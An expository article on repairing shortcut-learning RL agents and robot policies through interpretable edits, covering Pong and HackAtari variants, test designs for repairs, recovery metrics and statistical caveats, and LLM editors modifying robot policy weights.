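The editors could not have known from the practice tests which edits would still help on new episodes. The cube edit and the eyeglasses edit each gained six successes in practice, or 19 percentage points, but results vary so much between runs that 32 pairs of episodes can reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more. On the new episodes, the cube edit gained 25 points and the eyeglasses edit gained 14, which is within the range of chance. To their credit, four editors submitted the unedited policy instead of an edit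 they had little reason to trust.

After the experiment, the editor for stacking three cubes was given more time. It had found that the empty gripper often closed in the air above the first two cubes, and it built an edit to prevent this. In the practice episodes, these decisions fell from 73 to 5, but successes rose only from 16 to 17. On new episodes, successes rose from 35 to 39 of 64, again within chance. After the edit, the robot reached the third cube more often but still lacked the skill to place it reliably.

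*Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) found a similar pattern with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which changed how a robot policy represents 65 words or parts of words. Success on 765 reworded instructions rose from 86.3% to 92.0%. On the instructions that contained the edited words, it rose from 74.3% to 87.5%, and no outcome changed on the others. In 13 further sessions, however, GPT-6 Astra rejected 12 of its own candidate edits, and the one it kept brought no clear improvement.

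Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, are more optimistic about physical failures. They edit the network so that the robot makes a corrective movement when it enters a failure state the editor has already diagnosed. Like the diver rule in Seaquest, such an edit adds behaviour. But the editor must know which movement is needed and when, so the repair is narrower than giving the robot a general ability to place cubes.

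### What each editor could see and test

The editors differed in what they knew about the fault and in how they could check a change.

| Editor | Could see | Could test | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler and colleagues, Pong | The program, with the shortcut already known | The original game and LazyEnemy | Remove the shortcut |
| Participants in the cooking game | A small tree and the teammate's play | One round after each edit | A high score in the last round |
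| GPT-4o, cooking game | The trees, a record of play and the score | Each new version, with an AI partner | A higher score |
| Claude Opus, robot arm | The network's weights and activity, and recorded decisions | Up to two edits, on 32 episodes each | More successes |

Only Kohler and colleagues could test their edit in a game where the shortcut fails. As a partial substitute, the robot editors could replay a decision with the same images and a different instruction to see whether the wording changed the robot's action.

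The same technique would work for Pong, and a readable program makes it easy. An editor can take a recorded situation, change only the opponent's height, and see whether the program chooses a different move. A different move would show that the program depends on the opponent's position, even to an editor who did not know that the opponent follows the ball. The editor would still have to decide whether the dependence is a fault or a legitimate aid to aiming.

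## Testing the repair and measuring what it restored

Changing the opponent's height in a recorded situation shows whether one decision depends on that height. A repaired agent also has to win whole games, including games where the old cue no longer works, and it has to win them because of the edit.

### Five tests, in order

A thorough check of a repair would go through these tests:

1. Play the original game and compare the score with the unrepaired agent's. A clear drop means that the repair cost the agent some skill. The edit may have removed information the agent needed, as probably happened in Boxing, or the agent may need more training.
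2. Play a variant that breaks the targeted correlation, such as LazyEnemy. If the agent does well in the original game but fails here, either the shortcut has survived through a proxy or the variant has changed something else that matters.
3. Take recorded situations and change only the old cue, then only the new one. If the old cue still changes the move, the edit missed a test or a proxy. If the new cue doesn't, the agent is relying on something else.
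4. Play variants that the repair did not target. Failure suggests other shortcuts or a general difficulty with unfamiliar situations. It counts against the repair only if the unrepaired agent did better on the same variants.
5. Train another agent for just as long without the edit. If it passes the other tests too, the edit may not be what removed the shortcut.

The cue changes are easy to try on Kohler and colleagues' Pong program. In the earlier example, the ball and the opponent are both at height 0.60, the agent's paddle is at 0.30, and the program moves up. Each change moves only the ball or only the opponent to 0.10.

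| Program | Only the opponent moves | Only the ball moves |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Up becomes down | Still up |
| Edited | Still up | Up becomes down |

After the edit, the agent's move in this situation depends on the ball instead of the opponent. A tester would repeat this check over many situations and count how often the move alters when the ball is changed and when the opponent is changed.

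With other agents, the tester has to make the change in the list of objects, before the agent computes its relations. Otherwise the opponent would move while its distance to the paddle stayed the same, which is impossible in the game. If the agent also receives previous positions, the tester has to shift those too, or the opponent will appear to jump across the screen in one step.

Using the opponent's height to aim is still legitimate. But if the ball is going to miss the paddle by a wide margin, the paddle has to move towards it, so the opponent should not affect the agent's action.

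For an agent that never receives the opponent's position, changing the opponent is as uninformative as NoEnemy. The useful part of the test for that agent is changing the ball.

The comparison with an unedited agent matters because some agents avoid the shortcut without any repair. Derstroff and colleagues' unedited pixel-based agents scored 17 on NoEnemy. Blüml and colleagues trained agents on images that showed the objects, including the opponent, without the background. These agents scored 12 on LazyEnemy, compared with −15 for agents that saw the whole screen. If someone had deleted a concept from either of these agents before testing it, the deletion would have looked successful.

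All of these comparisons need enough training runs. Delfosse and colleagues' guided and unguided Pong agents differed by 0.3 points in the original game, with three runs of each and standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.9. The standard error of the difference is

√((1.8² + 1.9²) / 3) ≈ 1.5,

so the guided agents could really be two points worse and this experiment would probably not show it. For a difference of one point to exceed two standard errors, the researchers would need about 28 runs of each kind.

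### How much of the loss a repair wins back

Suppose the unrepaired agent scores *O* in the original game and *V* on the variant, and the repaired agent scores *V*′ on the variant. The recovery is the share of the loss that the repair wins back:

recovery = (*V*′ − *V*) / (*O* − *V*).

In Delfosse and colleagues' HackAtari experiments, pixel-based agents scored 16.0 in Pong and −12.6 on the LazyEnemy variant, a loss of 28.6 points. If a repair raised the LazyEnemy score to 10, it would recover 22.6 of the 28.6 lost points, or 79%. Recovery would be 0 if the repair changed nothing and negative if it lowered the LazyEnemy score.

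The measure works well here because the loss is large and the variant is about as hard as the original. The same experiments also show how it can go wrong. In the table below, retraining on the variant serves as the repair, and the last column gives the average scores of people who had practised only the original game.

| Variant | *O* | *V* | *V*′ | Recovery | People, original → variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
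| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | 107% | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Boxing with one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 90% | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 1,513% | 4,916 → 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2,344 → 12,200 |

The Frostbite figure is meaningless because the original agents lost only 48 points on the variant, so the formula divides a large gain by a very small loss. Someone testing a repair should first check that there is a substantial loss to recover.

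Judging by the human scores, Boxing with one arm is harder than ordinary Boxing. Even an agent that played this variant as well as anyone can might fall short of 100%, so the 90% probably understates what the retraining achieved.

Kangaroo has the opposite problem. The variant is much easier, so a repaired agent that scored 1,838 on it would have a recovery of 100% while doing far worse than an ordinary person. A score achieved on the variant itself, by a person or by an agent trained on it, would be a better standard than *O*. In Kangaroo, the trained agents also scored 0, so only a human score could serve as the standard.

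Pong also caps the score at 21, so recovery cannot exceed 117% with these starting scores. Two repairs that both reach 21 will look equally good even if one would do better against a stronger opponent.

A variant can also change how many points an agent gets for doing nothing sensible. In one variant of Asterix, the player becomes Obelix, and random play scores 2,063 instead of 219. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the random score *R* before they calculate how much performance changes:

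change = ((*V* − *R*ᵥ) − (*O* − *R*ₒ)) / |*O* − *R*ₒ|.

The pixel-based PPO agent scored 8,588 in the original Asterix and 5,594 in the Obelix version, a loss of 35%. After subtracting the random agent's score in each version, the loss is 58%. Recovery needs the same correction wherever the two random scores differ. In Pong they are equal, so they cancel out.

It is best to report the scores along with the percentage. The percentage can't be calculated exactly for either of the two repairs of readable Pong agents, because both papers show the repaired agents' results on the variant only in charts.

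### Accepting an edit only if the score holds up

Ringer and Tokic check the score during editing, though their aim is to shrink the tree rather than change the cue it uses. Their method runs the tree, counts how often play passes through each node, and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then measures the smaller tree's reward. If the reward is too low, the method splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately, so that it can keep the nodes that matter and remove the rest.

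For a starting tree with positive reward *R*, the new tree's reward must be at least

min( max(*R*ₚᵣₑᵥ − *δR*, *φR*), (1 − *δ*)*R* ),

where *R*ₚᵣₑᵥ is the reward of the last accepted tree. The tolerance *δ* limits how much reward one step may lose. The floor *φR* stops many small losses from adding up to a large one. The outer minimum keeps the requirement from rising too far when a pruned tree happens to score better than the original.

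For example, when *R* = 236.5, *δ* = 0.2 and *φ* = 0.5, if the last accepted tree scored 200, the next one must score at least 200 − 47.3 = 152.7. If the last one scored 150, the tolerance alone would allow 102.7, but the floor raises the minimum to 118.3.

The floor depends on taking the larger of the two values inside the brackets. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix takes the smaller one, which could let the reward keep drifting below the floor, so anyone who reuses the method would do better to follow the equation.

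Ringer and Tokic publish part of the record for a lunar landing task with continuous controls. The plus-or-minus figures show how much the rewards varied.

| Leaves | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 121 | 136.8 ± 157.8 |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

The tree with 33 leaves kept 82% of the original reward with about 3% of the leaves, which makes it far easier to read. As the tree shrinks, though, the reward drops to 136.8 at 121 leaves and then rises again. Some of the removed branches may have been harmful, as Ringer and Tokic suggest for similar rises in other tasks, but much of the change could be noise. If the plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations between attempts, each tree would need about 52 attempts before the difference between the original reward (236.5)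 and the 33-leaf tree's reward (194.1) exceeded two standard errors.

Noise also makes an acceptance rule more lenient than it looks. A harmful edit can pass because the new tree had a lucky set of games, and the method retries rejected removals when it runs out of new ones, which gives them another chance to pass by luck. Testing the final tree on games not used to accept any edit would give a fairer estimate of its reward.

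### Why the training score can favour the shortcut

More games would not make this rule detect shortcuts, because Ringer and Tokic measure reward only in the training environment. In the original Pong, an agent that follows the opponent earns nearly as much reward as one that follows the ball.

The rule could even help the shortcut survive. For example, a Pong tree might usually follow the opponent but have a branch for moments when the opponent's position doesn't match the ball's. Play rarely reaches this branch in the original game, so the method tries to remove it early. Removing it barely changes the reward, so the rule accepts the change. The smaller tree is easier to read, but it depends completely on the opponent and would constantly need the missing branch on LazyEnemy.

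A good repair can fail a test that allows almost no loss of reward. This happens if following the opponent earns slightly more than following the ball, perhaps because the ball flickers. Keeping the best-scoring of several trees, as INTERPRETER does with its ten, favors the shortcut for the same reason.

The remedy is to accept an edit only if the agent's score stays above one minimum in the original game and another on LazyEnemy. The first minimum would protect the agent's skill, and the second would rule out edits that keep the shortcut or make it worse. Ringer and Tokic's method could apply this rule with little change, though it would require playing more games. The counts that decide which branches to remove should also come from both games.

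### What the HackAtari study found in 2025

The 2025 study by Blüml and colleagues is the largest source of evidence on variants that a repair did not target. They tested agents on about thirty of the more than 224 variations HackAtari offered by then, covering 17 of its 33 games.

Because the code of the original Atari games is not public, anyone making a variant has to find the right place in the console's memory to change, and it is easy to get this wrong. Pong stores the opponent's height in two memory cells, and overwriting one of them has no effect because the game restores it at the next step. The JAXtari games of Delfosse and colleagues avoid this search because people can edit the games' code directly. The 2024 version of LazyEnemy compared successive positions of the ball to see which way it was going, while the 2025 version reads the ball's speed from memory. The two versions should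 behave almost identically, but small differences between scores from the two papers may not mean much.

The study checked the variants' difficulty with human players, and its analysis kept 128 of the 160 people who completed the check. Each practised one of fifteen games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variant for 15 minutes each. They generally improved, but the main exception was Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze, where their average score fell from 997 to 674.

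The human players all played the variant last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. The Freeway instruction page printed in the paper also describes the modification, which gives players information that no agent had. In Pong the improvement was small, from −15.2 to −12.2, and the margins of error overlap widely. These caveats don't change the conclusion much, because the pixel-based PPO agent fell from 7,225 to 357 in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, and a somewhat harder maze cannot explain a loss of that size.

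The SCoBots' overall drop of 20% was the smallest in the study, but some variants change only colours, which the decision trees did not need. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turned red, for example, the SCoBots score stayed at 21 while the pixel-based PPO agent's fell from 391 to 4.

The SCoBots also started from lower scores in some games, which left less room for a drop. Their score of 21 in Breakout is below the expert human score of 30.5, and an agent that plays equally poorly in both versions of a game shows no drop at all. IMPALA, a pixel-based agent, lost more than half its performance in ten of the fifteen games but still averaged above the expert human level on the variants. Which agent is more robust depends on whether robustness is measured by the drop in score or by the score that remains.

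Changes to the gameplay were harder for SCoBots. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between floating blocks of ice, its score fell from 1,931 to 70 when the blocks stood still in a line. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, the score fell from 3,620 to 90, and in Seaquest without enemies it was 0. In Freeway, however, stopping the cars raised the score from 30 to 41.

The 20% is evidence about agents with readable concepts and decision trees, not about the effect of deleting a shortcut, because these agents may not have been repaired. Blüml and colleagues say that the developers of SCoBots supplied the agents, but not whether the agents were guided. The scores are mixed evidence. In Boxing the agents scored 51, closer to the guided agents' 69 in the earlier paper than to the unguided agents' 97. But in Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts they scored 0, although an agent trained with the extra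 reward for climbing should have had a good chance of reaching the joey. Eight of the fifteen games were not in the original SCoBots experiments, so for those games there is no published list of what an expert would have removed.

### Does fixing one cue make an agent more robust in general?

More direct evidence comes from other agents that Blüml and colleagues trained on binary masks, which mark where the objects are but leave out their colours. This amounts to deleting every colour concept before training. The agents then played some variants that changed the colours and others that changed something else.

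| Game | Original | Colour change | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 96 (player turns red) | −65 (boxers swap positions) |
| Freeway | 33 | 33 (all cars turn black) | 0 (all cars stop) |

Removing colour protected the agents completely against colour changes but did not help when the boxers swapped places or the cars stopped. Removing the opponent concept from a Pong agent probably gives similarly narrow protection, and there is no reason to expect the agent to cope better when the ball drifts or gravity pulls the paddle down.

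Derstroff and colleagues' relative coordinates are more encouraging because they removed most of the loss on altered games. But they changed how the agent received every position rather than repairing one cue. For general robustness, a better description of the scene looks more promising than a series of deletions. Deletion is still the right repair for a specific, known shortcut.

Blüml and colleagues warn that researchers may start to tailor agents to HackAtari's particular variations. Repairs could be tailored in the same way. Someone who edits a policy, tests it on LazyEnemy, and edits it again until it passes has used LazyEnemy as training data, even if the agent never learned from it directly. A sensible precaution is to set aside a few variants and use them only once, after the last edit.

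### The published repairs side by side

None of the repairs below has gone through all five tests. The papers usually report a score in the original game, and for the Pong shortcut they also report one on a suitable variant. They don't report changing the old and new cues separately in recorded situations, and few isolate the edit from other changes made at the same time. For the HackAtari experiment, Delfosse and colleagues did not report how the agents retrained on LazyEnemy play against the normal opponent.

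The numbers of runs are not fully comparable, because the counts for SCoBots and HackAtari refer to separate training runs, while Kohler and colleagues generally repeated the distillation three to five times. "Chart only" means the paper shows the result in a chart without printing the number.

| Repair | Fault | Edit | Retraining | Original game | Variant or intended goal | Runs | Main missing controls |
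|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoBots, Pong | Shortcut | Delete the opponent and other concepts | Yes | 17.2 → 17.5 | NoEnemy: near random → success (chart only) | 3 | Deleting only the opponent; changing the ball's position |
| INTERPRETER, Pong | Shortcut | Test the ball instead of the opponent | No | 15.5 → about the same | LazyEnemy: no drop after the edit (chart only) | 3–5 | A program that depends more on the opponent; other variants |
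| HackAtari, Pong | Shortcut | Train on LazyEnemy | Yes | 16.0 → not reported | LazyEnemy: −12.6 → 18.1 | 3 | Original game after retraining |
| SYMPOL, DistShift | Shortcut | Randomise the goal and lava | Yes | Solved before the repair | Moved goal or lava: stuck → solved | Examples only | Success rates |
| SCoBots, Kangaroo | Wrong reward and missing skill | Add a reward; delete concepts and actions | Yes | 2,777 → 4,050 | Level completed: never → 100% | 3 | The reward alone; ladders in new places |
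| SCoBots, Skiing | Reward comes too late | Add a reward; delete concepts | Yes | −23,004 → −6,530 | None | 3 | The reward alone; any variant |
| INTERPRETER, Seaquest | Wrong reward | Add a rule for surfacing | No | Not reported | At least one diver saved: 18.6% → 98.5% | 3–5 | Game score; rescues of all six divers |
| INTERPRETER, Tennis | One small tree cannot play both sides | Join two programs | New distillation only | Higher (chart only) | None | 3–5 | Any variant |
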